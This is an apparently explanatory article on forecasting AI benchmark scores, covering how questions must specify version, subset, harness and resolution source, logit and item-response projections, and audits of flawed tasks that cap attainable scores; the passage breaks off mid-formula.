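# How saturation and reporting choices affect forecasts of frontier AI benchmark scores

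## What a forecast of a benchmark score has to specify

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A model's benchmark score is the share of those tasks it passes under stated conditions, so a model that passes 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%. Developers publish scores when they announce a model, and outside testers publish their own. Forecasts of future scores come from surveys, prediction markets and expert panels.

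AI developers are among the people who want such forecasts. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists forecasting among the purposes of the measurements the company makes under its Preparedness Framework, its procedures for monitoring catastrophic risks from its models. Coding scores counted there towards a risk level for models that can act on their own. Others want to know how soon AI could do the work of AI research. A survey by AI Digest asked for the best 2025 scores on five benchmarks that Epoch AI, a research organisation, groups under AI research and development. Such forecasts can become outdated quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published this,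 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% on one edition of that set.

### How a SWE-bench task works

To build SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and included tests that failed before the change and passed after it.

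One task comes from sympy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user reports that the function kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable before assigning it a value. The model gets the report and the whole codebase from before the fix, and must return a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The grading software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model doesn't see. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed on the old code and passed after a human programmer fixed it; here, the test checks that kernS returns 2*x/(x-1). The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after that fix, so they catch a patch that fixes kernS but breaks something else. The patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both sets.

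In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Some of the failures were the benchmark's fault. A test might insist on an error message that the issue report never mentioned, for example. OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers go through 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and threw out any task in which even one of them found a serious problem. That removed 68.3%. From the remainder came SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% after managing 16% on the original set. (Some flawed tasks survived the screening, and they limit how high a score can go.)

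Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimate that around 90% of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and report that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that models' scores on the benchmark rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. The benchmark is therefore approaching saturation, meaning that top scores are so near the highest attainable score that it hardly separates better models from worse ones.

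Developers have been moving to *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor from the company Scale AI. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. Both benchmarks are graded the same way.

FrontierMath covers research-level mathematics. It has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in the harder Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. Each problem earns one point or none. Two Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41, so each problem changes a Tier 4 score by 2.4 percentage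 points.

### Three different targets

Someone who asks how well "the next model" will do may mean the score of one developer's next flagship, the best score any model will have reached by some date, or the date a model first passes some threshold. Forecasters switch between these questions without noticing, and the correct answers can differ by several points or many months.

When forecasting the score of one developer's next flagship model, the main evidence is that developer's past scores and how much they usually improve from one model to the next. Timing matters less, because the forecast is tied to the model's release rather than to a fixed date.

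The frontier score is the best score any eligible model has achieved on a benchmark by a given date. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, asked for the frontier scores on four benchmarks before September 2026 in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, though it later annulled the part about FrontierMath Tier 4. A frontier score cannot fall while the tasks and scoring stay the same, because a lower score from a new model doesn't replace the previous best.

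A forecast for either target should assign a probability to every possible score. Forecasters usually summarise this distribution by its median and its 10th and 90th percentiles. The result is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and it has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile and a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th.

The median forecast for the frontier score can be several points higher than the median for any single model. Suppose that three developers will each release one model before a deadline, and that a forecaster gives each model's score the same normal distribution, with a median of 70%, a 10th percentile of 63.6% and a 90th percentile of 76.4%. If the scores are independent, the chance that all three models miss 70% is one in eight, so the best score has a seven in eight chance of beating it. The median for the best score is the value x at which F(x)³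 = 0.5, where F(x) is the chance that a single model scores x or less. This gives F(x) = 0.794 and an x of about 74%, four points above the median for each model.

Assuming independence overstates the effect, because developers draw on much the same research and their scores tend to beat or miss expectations together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the median for the best score drops to about 73%. The effect is also very small when one developer is well ahead. With medians of 75%, 65% and 65% and the same spread, the best of the three scores has a median of 75.3%. The adjustment is therefore worth making mainly when the leading developers have similar medians.

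Forecasting when a model will reach a threshold is equivalent to forecasting the frontier score, because the chance that some model has reached 90% by 31 December is the chance that the frontier score on that date is at least 90%. The community estimate for Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) was at one stage 7 January 2026, from 15 forecasters. The median answer in AI Digest's survey was nearly the same forecast, a score of 88% at the end of 2025. Both were too optimistic, since the best score by the end of that year was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI.

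Forecasting the date when scores will reach a threshold is riskier than forecasting a score, though. A four-point error in the level shifts the date by two months if scores are rising by two points a month, but by eight months if they are rising by half a point a month, as can happen close to saturation. If flawed tasks keep the highest attainable score below the threshold, scores will never reach it. Metaculus set its question to stay open until the end of 2061.

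### What the wording has to settle

A forecast of a benchmark score is meaningful only if the question specifies the benchmark version, the task subset, the number of attempts, the harness, the effort setting, the eligible models, the resolution source and the deadline. Several of these choices can change the answer by more than a year's progress would.

A forecast has to specify the version of the benchmark, because a change of version can change a model's score as much as GPT-4o's, which rose from 16% to 33.2%. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Anyone who had already forecast a score for the end of that year then needed to know which version would settle their question. The rules of Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* say that the new version settles the question if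 Epoch AI releases an update of comparable difficulty, but someone still has to decide whether the difficulty is comparable.

The choice of subset matters most on SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng and colleagues split into 731 public tasks, 276 commercial tasks from startups' private codebases, and 858 tasks held back to check later for overfitting. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public set and 9.1% of the commercial set, so a forecast has to specify the subset. On SWE-bench Verified the differences are subtler, because testers drop tasks that will not run on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports using 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that its own omissions shift the score by about 0.1 points for one model it checked and by 3.2 points in the worst case. Even 0.1 points can matter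 when a score is very close to a threshold.

A forecast has to specify how many attempts the model gets at each task. Anthropic distinguishes pass@1, the success rate on a single try, from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on any given try scores 50% at pass@1 and about 94% at pass@4. Manifold's FrontierMath rules exclude pass@k, on the grounds that mathematicians have to commit to one answer.

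The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, prompts, limits and retries. It can shift a score by several points. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a bare command-line harness, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The effort setting governs how much a model reasons before it answers, and testers add limits of their own. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI raised its token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write) tenfold in November 2025 because models kept exceeding the old one. It then retested only some recent, strong models, so a trend line through that date mixes scores from two sets of conditions.

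An eligibility rule determines which models count. Whether it includes models available only to vetted users has become an important question. Manifold's Tier 4 rules allow any system with any tools, as long as running it costs no more than having a human reach the same result. They also allow a score to be lowered if much of it comes from contamination, which is a model's exposure to the benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes the final decisions on how these rules apply, so people betting on the market are partly forecasting Lifland's judgement.

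The resolution source is the page or body whose published number settles the question. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* uses only Scale AI's public leaderboard. If a developer announces a higher score in December, it won't count unless it appears on that leaderboard. A forecast also has to define its deadline carefully, because a model can come out in the last week of the year and not be independently tested until January. On Tier 4, Manifold leaves such late results to Lifland's discretion.

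### Two questions about Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question about the exam on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, leaves little room for dispute about the result. The answer comes from one column of one table on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, as it stands at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on that day. The question also gives a starting point, the 38.3% that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had on 2 February 2026.

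Good Judgment Open's question doesn't mention the harness, the effort setting or the number of attempts, but it points to a single dashboard, so they are whatever the Center for AI Safety uses. Forecasters therefore have to study how the Center runs its tests, and other leaderboards are only rough guides. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for all 2,500 questions, has a top score of 54.8%, plus or minus about two points. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, excludes the questions with pictures, leaving 2,158, and has listed a best score of 55.5%. Even the question's tight wording leaves a risk, because in September 2026 the Center released a revised edition, HLE-Rolling, with some easy questions swapped for harder ones. If it ever moved its dashboard column to that edition, the forecasting question would presumably move too.

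An early crowd forecast on this question gave a 34% chance to a score between 50% and 55%, a 45% chance to one between 55% and 65%, and a 21% chance to one between 65% and 75%. Spreading each probability evenly over its range gives a median of about 58.6%, a 10th percentile of 51.5%, and a 90th percentile of 70.2%. The crowd gave no chance to a score under 50%, although the best score at the time was below 40%.

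Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) concerned the same exam a year earlier. Its title specifies the subset (the "full" exam) and the deadline (before 2026), but "best score by an AI" could mean the top of a particular leaderboard or any number in a developer's announcement, perhaps from a model with web search. The 14 forecasters had a median of 64.6%, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 50.6% to 75.1%. These forecasts were far too high by the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, where the best score was still 38.3% a month after the deadline. They might have been closer to the best score from a source that accepted other harnesses. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, with the same deadline, removed most of the ambiguity by naming Scale AI's leaderboard and the version of the exam that includes pictures. It also allowed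 a consensus of reliable sources to be used if the leaderboard went out of date.

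## Projecting the next score from past scores

Most forecasts of a benchmark score begin by extending the recent trend. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Extending that rise in a straight line gives a plausible 86.9% after another six months, but it gives 98.9% after eighteen months and 104.9% after two years, which exceeds the maximum score of 100%.

Benchmark scores start to rise more slowly well before they reach 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores generally follow an S-shaped curve over time. They rise slowly while nearly every task is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again once only the hardest tasks are left.

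### Working in logits

The usual remedy is to project on the logit scale. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of passed tasks to failed ones. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 94.1% has 2.77, so going from 80% to 94.1% counts as much progress as going from 50% to 80%. On this scale the standard S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. To turn a logit x back into a score, the forecaster applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

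On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 74.9% (a logit of 1.09) to 80.9% (a logit of 1.44) in six months, a gain of 0.35 logits. Another gain of that size would give a logit of 1.79, or about 85.7%. Further steps give 89.5%, 92.4% and 94.5%, so the projected gains shrink as the score approaches 100%. Adding another 6 percentage points instead gives 86.9% for the next six months, only 1.2 points higher. The choice of scale matters much more for forecasts a year or more ahead.

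A projection from two scores is sensitive to error in the latest score, because that error shifts both the starting point and the slope. If the latest score had been 79.9%, perhaps because of a slightly weaker harness, the projection would have been 84.1%, or 1.6 points lower. The method also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, so its projections near the top will be too high if flawed tasks keep the maximum achievable score below 100%.

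Scores can rise very fast in the middle of the curve. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in eight months, or seven points a month, while scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising one point a month. In logits, the SWE-Bench Pro score rose from −1.19 to 1.41, or 0.32 a month. A score p that gains r logits a month rises by about p(1 − p)r a month. At 0.32 logits a month, that is eight points a month when the score is 50%, three at 90% and one and a half at 95%.

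Position on the curve explains only part of the difference between the two benchmarks, because SWE-Bench Pro rose more than five times as fast even in logits. Some of that rise may reflect changes in test conditions. Deng and colleagues report 42.7% on the same public tasks for Claude Sonnet 4, a model older than the benchmark, so the starting score of 23.3% probably comes from a more restrictive setup. Starting from 42.7% would cut the rise from 2.60 logits to 1.70. SWE-bench Verified may also have been close to its upper limit. The rate of progress on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even in logits.

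### Fitting a curve to many scores

Using more scores makes the slope less dependent on any one of them. The simplest way is to fit

score = σ(a·x + b)

to all the record-setting scores, where x is either the model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training it). The fitting procedure chooses a and b to bring the curve as close as possible to the scores. With the release date as x, this is the logit projection again, with a line through many points instead of two.

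Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a paper from the MATS research programme and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared this direct fit with a two-step route. The two-step route predicts a general measure of ability, z, and then predicts the benchmark score from that:

z = c·x + d

score = σ(e·z + f)

Each of the six forecasting methods starts from either date or compute and predicts the benchmark score directly or through one of two general measures, Elo or PC-1. The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. As in chess, a model's rating depends on which opponents it beats. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

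Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(ec·x + ed + f), which is the same kind of curve as the direct fit. But the two-step route can use more data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models and the sigmoid to every model, assuming that ability and score are related in the same way for weaker models.

The comparison used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public list of results, and the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The models were sorted by release date and split into four groups of about equal size. Each method was fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) for frontier models, in percentage points.

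| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using PC-1 as an intermediate step cut the error of forecasts from release date by about a third, but using Elo as an intermediate step made forecasts from compute much less accurate. Even the best method was typically off by eight points. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because there were few frontier models to test on and some test periods were only two months long.

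### The forecasts for January 2026

For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo, then used Elo to predict benchmark scores. They chose Elo over training compute because developers of most frontier models no longer publish compute, but almost all of those models have Elo ratings.

They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Elicitation is the effort put into getting the best out of a model with better tools, prompts and retries. The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified used 17 models they tested themselves in one simple harness, with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecast added scores from public leaderboards. Elicitation made a large difference at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. On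 Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark that fewer people had worked on, the two forecasts for January 2026 were much closer together, at 55% and 66%.

For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, the forecasts were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the high-elicitation forecast was about six points too high, much like AI Digest's survey. That miss is within the method's usual error in the backtest, but near the top of the curve it equals about eight months of progress at the benchmark's recent rate.

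Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, if anything, because nearly all the models in their data came from before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on general measures did speed up, but the SWE-bench Verified score still came in below the forecast. Their curve assumed an upper limit of 100%, which may be part of the reason.

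The low-elicitation forecast of 54% was probably too low, but it is harder to check because it applies to one simple harness and most published scores come from others. For the forecast to be right, the simple harness would have had to lower the best model's score by about 27 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored only seven points lower in the Center for AI Safety's bare harness than OpenAI had reported.

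Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when the high-elicitation score would reach 90%. Their central estimate was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval extends five months before the central estimate and eighteen months after it. Intervals for dates close to saturation are usually longer on the late side.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Elo ratings measure which answers people prefer in a chat, which is only indirectly related to fixing software bugs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates general ability from benchmark scores instead. It uses item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In the terms of that theory, the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

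score = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty)).

Each model has a latent ability, a single number estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination, which Epoch AI calls its slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the discrimination determines how quickly the score changes as ability moves away from that point.

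Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can therefore saturate at different speeds. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a discrimination of 0.21 and WeirdML 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80%, a change of 2.77 logits, takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together. This works because the same models appear on many benchmarks, which links the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current fit, which estimates abilities for 264 models. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

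Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. At 14 points a year, the frontier score would go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on a benchmark like ARC-AGI, and in two and a half years on one like WeirdML.

Extending the line to 12 November 2026 gives an ability of 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is at the top of the interval and six points above the line, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the trend rate. The comparison is slightly inexact because, as Epoch AI explains, new results can also change the values of older models.

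A forecaster can put a projected ability into the formula to get a projected score. The trend projects an ability of 169.9 for 31 December 2026, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.3. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a discrimination of 0.1, that gives a score of about 50%, with an interval from 41% to 65%. This interval allows only for uncertainty about ability. Models of equal ability also get different scores on the same benchmark, and Epoch AI gives this scatter a standard deviation of 2k√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and k is the benchmark's own noise level. If k were 0.1, the standard deviation would be 10 points at an expected score of 50%, and the interval would widen to roughly 31% to 72%.

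Ho and colleagues found that the formula explained, on average, 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. SWE-bench Verified was an exception, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring higher than its general ability implied and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scoring lower. Someone forecasting the score of Anthropic's next flagship should therefore check how far the company's recent models have scored above the formula's predictions and add a similar amount to the prediction for the new model.

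### Upper boundaries and prediction intervals

Training compute can also serve to estimate the best score that is realistically attainable. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 5,000 models that others had tested and about 2,000 that they tested themselves. They fitted an upper boundary of the form

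boundary = y₀ + L·σ(a + β·z),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the lowest value the curve can take and y₀ + L is the highest, which can be less than 100%. They wanted 98% of models with a given amount of compute to score below the boundary. To achieve this, the fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Aiming for 98% instead of the maximum keeps a few freak results from determining the curve. With 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

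Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a boundary from one period still held in the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics problems, too many newer models exceeded it, which suggests that developers were getting better results from the same compute. The check covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it does little to test forecasts for a model with more compute than any before it. The method is better suited to predicting the score of an open model of known size than the frontier score.

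Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, use several latent skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, and calculate prediction intervals for models that nobody has tested. They group models into families, such as Llama 3, whose members share much of their design and training. A model's skills are

θ = α + βᵀx,

where α is the family's common level of each skill, x contains the model's size and amount of training data, and β measures how much these matter. The expected score on a benchmark is

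μ = γ + (1 − γ)·σ(λᵀθ + b),

where γ is the score from guessing, λ gives the weight of each skill on that benchmark and b reflects how easy it is. The actual score follows a beta distribution, which always lies between 0 and 1, with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ). The larger φ is, the less the scores scatter.

A prediction interval from such a model has to cover both the uncertainty in α and the scatter of the beta distribution. If φ is 50, the scatter has a standard deviation of 5.6 points at an expected score of 80% and 3.1 points at 95%. Results from other models in the same family narrow down α, so the interval is tightest for a new size of model in a familiar family. The next frontier model is harder to forecast because it may belong to a new family, and its developer may not disclose its size or training data.

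### Where the spread comes from

Individual scores scatter around even a correct trend line. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, estimates a single ability for each model from its scores on many benchmarks and finds a residual standard deviation of 0.449 logits. If scatter of that size is normally distributed in logits, a forecast centred on 80% has a 10th percentile of 69% and a 90th percentile of 88%, while one centred on 95% has a narrower range, from 91% to 97%. The standard deviation is calculated across many models and benchmarks, so successive records on a single benchmark probably scatter less. A frontier score cannot fall, so a forecaster has to move any probability assigned to scores below the current record to the record itself.

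The slope is uncertain too, and this matters more the further ahead the forecast is. For a straight line fitted to n points, the variance of a new point at time t is

s²·[1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²],

where s is the residual standard deviation, tᵢ are the dates of the existing points and t̄ is their average. The 1 in the brackets represents the scatter of the new point, and the final term represents the uncertain slope. Over a single step the slope makes little difference. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the yearly rise in ability had a 95% interval of about 20% either way, and changing the SWE-bench Verified step by that much moves the six-month projection only to 84.9% or 86.6%.

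To calculate the interval for its index, Epoch AI fits a separate line to each of 500 resampled versions of the index, adds the scatter around each line, and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the combined distribution. The interval widens from 8.0 points in June 2026, when the data used to fit the line end, to 10.1 points by 1 January 2027.

Such intervals assume that the trend is a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to four measures of progress. It tested each curve on later data, mainly from the following six months. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. A two-year forecast therefore needs a wider interval than any one of these curves provides.

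Release dates add error because the frontier score stays flat until a new model beats the record, while a fitted line rises every day. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. By 1 September the line had risen to about 165.2, but no later model in the data Epoch AI used that day had beaten the record. The line was almost three points too high on that date and six points too low in mid-November. In a forecast for one developer's next flagship, the release date is also unknown. At SWE-bench Verified's recent rate, a record-setting model would score 83.5% if released after three months and 87.7% if released after nine.

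Jumps between model generations are harder to allow for. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 65.5% of the tasks on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, solved 45.3%. This was the largest jump Mercor had recorded between consecutive frontier releases on that benchmark. In logits the jump was 0.83, more than twice the six-month rise on SWE-bench Verified. Part of it may reflect where APEX-SWE was on its curve. Fable 5 was 4.8 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the ECI, which would predict a score of about 69% if APEX-SWE were as steep as ARC-AGI. But a 4.8-point gain on the ECI normally takes four months, and no trend line could have predicted that it would arrive in 12 days. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview also jumped ahead of the trend.

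New training methods can change the slope as well. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before this change, would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Forecasters are unlikely to recognise such a change immediately, since Ho and colleagues' method typically took two to three months to detect a doubling of the rate of progress in simulations. The method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the rate had not changed.

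### When simple extrapolation is better

A straight line in logits is probably good enough when a benchmark has several recent scores from the same harness, none of them near 0% or 100%, and the forecast is only one or two releases ahead. The richer models also use evidence from other benchmarks, but translating that evidence into a score on this one adds error. The added error can be large. In Pimpale and colleagues' results, predicting from compute through Elo gave an error of 19.7 points, while predicting directly from compute gave 11.9.

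Extrapolating from a benchmark's own past scores is also safer when those scores don't follow general ability closely. Ho and colleagues suggest doing this where differences between particular skills are a serious problem, and SWE-bench Verified looks like such a case. They tested how well various benchmarks and their general measure of ability predicted the length of task each model could complete, measured by the time it would take a human. The general measure explained 85% of the variation, while predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average for every model.

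A more complicated curve does not always help, either. Epoch AI found that one straight line through all the models predicted later WeirdML results better than any of the seven alternatives. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, which could explain why progress there did not accelerate. The comparison could also have missed a change in the rate of progress, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

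The richer models are most useful for a new benchmark, which has too few scores to show a trend, but their forecasts for it may be too low. Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of the scores are close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat. Suppose a benchmark has a discrimination of 0.1 and a true difficulty of 165, but its estimated difficulty is 170. The formula then predicts a score of 50% for a model with an ability of 170, which will actually score 62%.

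## Estimating the highest score a benchmark allows

Projecting scores on the logit scale assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. Flawed tasks usually make that impossible. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a change to pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, so that it reads type hints. The tests import get_annotation, a helper function from the original change that the issue report never mentions. If a model solves the problem with a function of a different name, the tests crash on the import. In another task, the issue report describes one bug in sympy's nthroot_mod function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model that fixes only the reported bug fails.

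Other flaws raise scores, such as tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. Only flaws that fail correct solutions lower the highest attainable score, so a forecaster who reads that 30% of a benchmark is broken needs to know which kind of flaw is involved.

If grading marks every correct solution wrong on a share f of the tasks, a perfect model scores 1 − f, which is the simple ceiling. Estimating f requires an audit, in which experts or AI models check the tasks for mistakes.

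### Three audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, as with get_annotation. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out, as with nthroot_mod, and 5.1% had other problems.

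OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and flawed tasks are more common among those, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. A safer assumption is that the 362 tasks o3 solved reliably have no flaw that blocks a correct solution. That leaves 82 flawed tasks out of 500, or 16.4%, and a simple ceiling of 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, less than three points below this estimate. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

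By July 2026 OpenAI had audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and withdrawn that recommendation as well. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews. In the first, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, which gives a simple ceiling of about 70%.

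That ceiling is probably too low, because the 30% includes tasks with lenient tests. The engineers most often chose low test coverage as the fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the flawed share is similar in the two reviews, at 24.7% and 23.3%, and the ceiling rises to between 75% and 77%. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, some of which may also be flawed.

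An early estimate of a benchmark's error rate can be far too low, as FrontierMath shows. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, reviewers checked a random sample of problems a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20, as Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson reported in *FrontierMath* (2024). A notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later the figure was 42%, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the second version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

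A similar thing happened on a smaller scale with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) report that a mathematician went through every problem twice and edited 647 of them. Two mathematicians then examined 100 answers on which two automated graders had disagreed, and found that 14 involved errors the first check had missed. Eleven were wrong or incomplete reference answers, and three were problems whose ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve them. Errors are more common where graders disagree, so the rate in the whole set is presumably lower than 14%.

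Checking a reference answer properly means solving the problem, which on FrontierMath can take a specialist days. Few reviewers will do that for hundreds of problems. A strong model can attempt them all, and if it repeatedly gives the same answer to a problem and that answer differs from the reference, the problem is an obvious candidate for review. Estimates of a benchmark's error rate made when models could solve hardly any of its problems are therefore likely to be too low.

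Grading errors can lower the highest achievable score even when every task is sound. Omni-MATH's original grader is a language model that often failed to recognise equivalent formulas. When Ballon and colleagues replaced it with a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, one model's score on the hardest problems rose by 12 points. SWE-bench avoids this particular problem by running tests to grade answers.

### Scores above the simple ceiling

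A model soon exceeded the simple ceiling of 83.6% that the audit implies for SWE-bench Verified. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, Anthropic reported an average score of 93.9% over five trials, about ten points above that ceiling. On SWE-Bench Pro, the top score in OpenAI's own audit was 80.3%, also about ten points above the simple ceiling of 70%.

A score can exceed 1 − f because models pass some of the flawed tasks. Let p be a model's pass rate on the sound tasks and q its pass rate on the flawed ones. Its score is then

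S = (1 − f)p + fq.

The simple ceiling is the case where p = 1 and q = 0. Solving for q gives

q = (S − (1 − f)p)/f,

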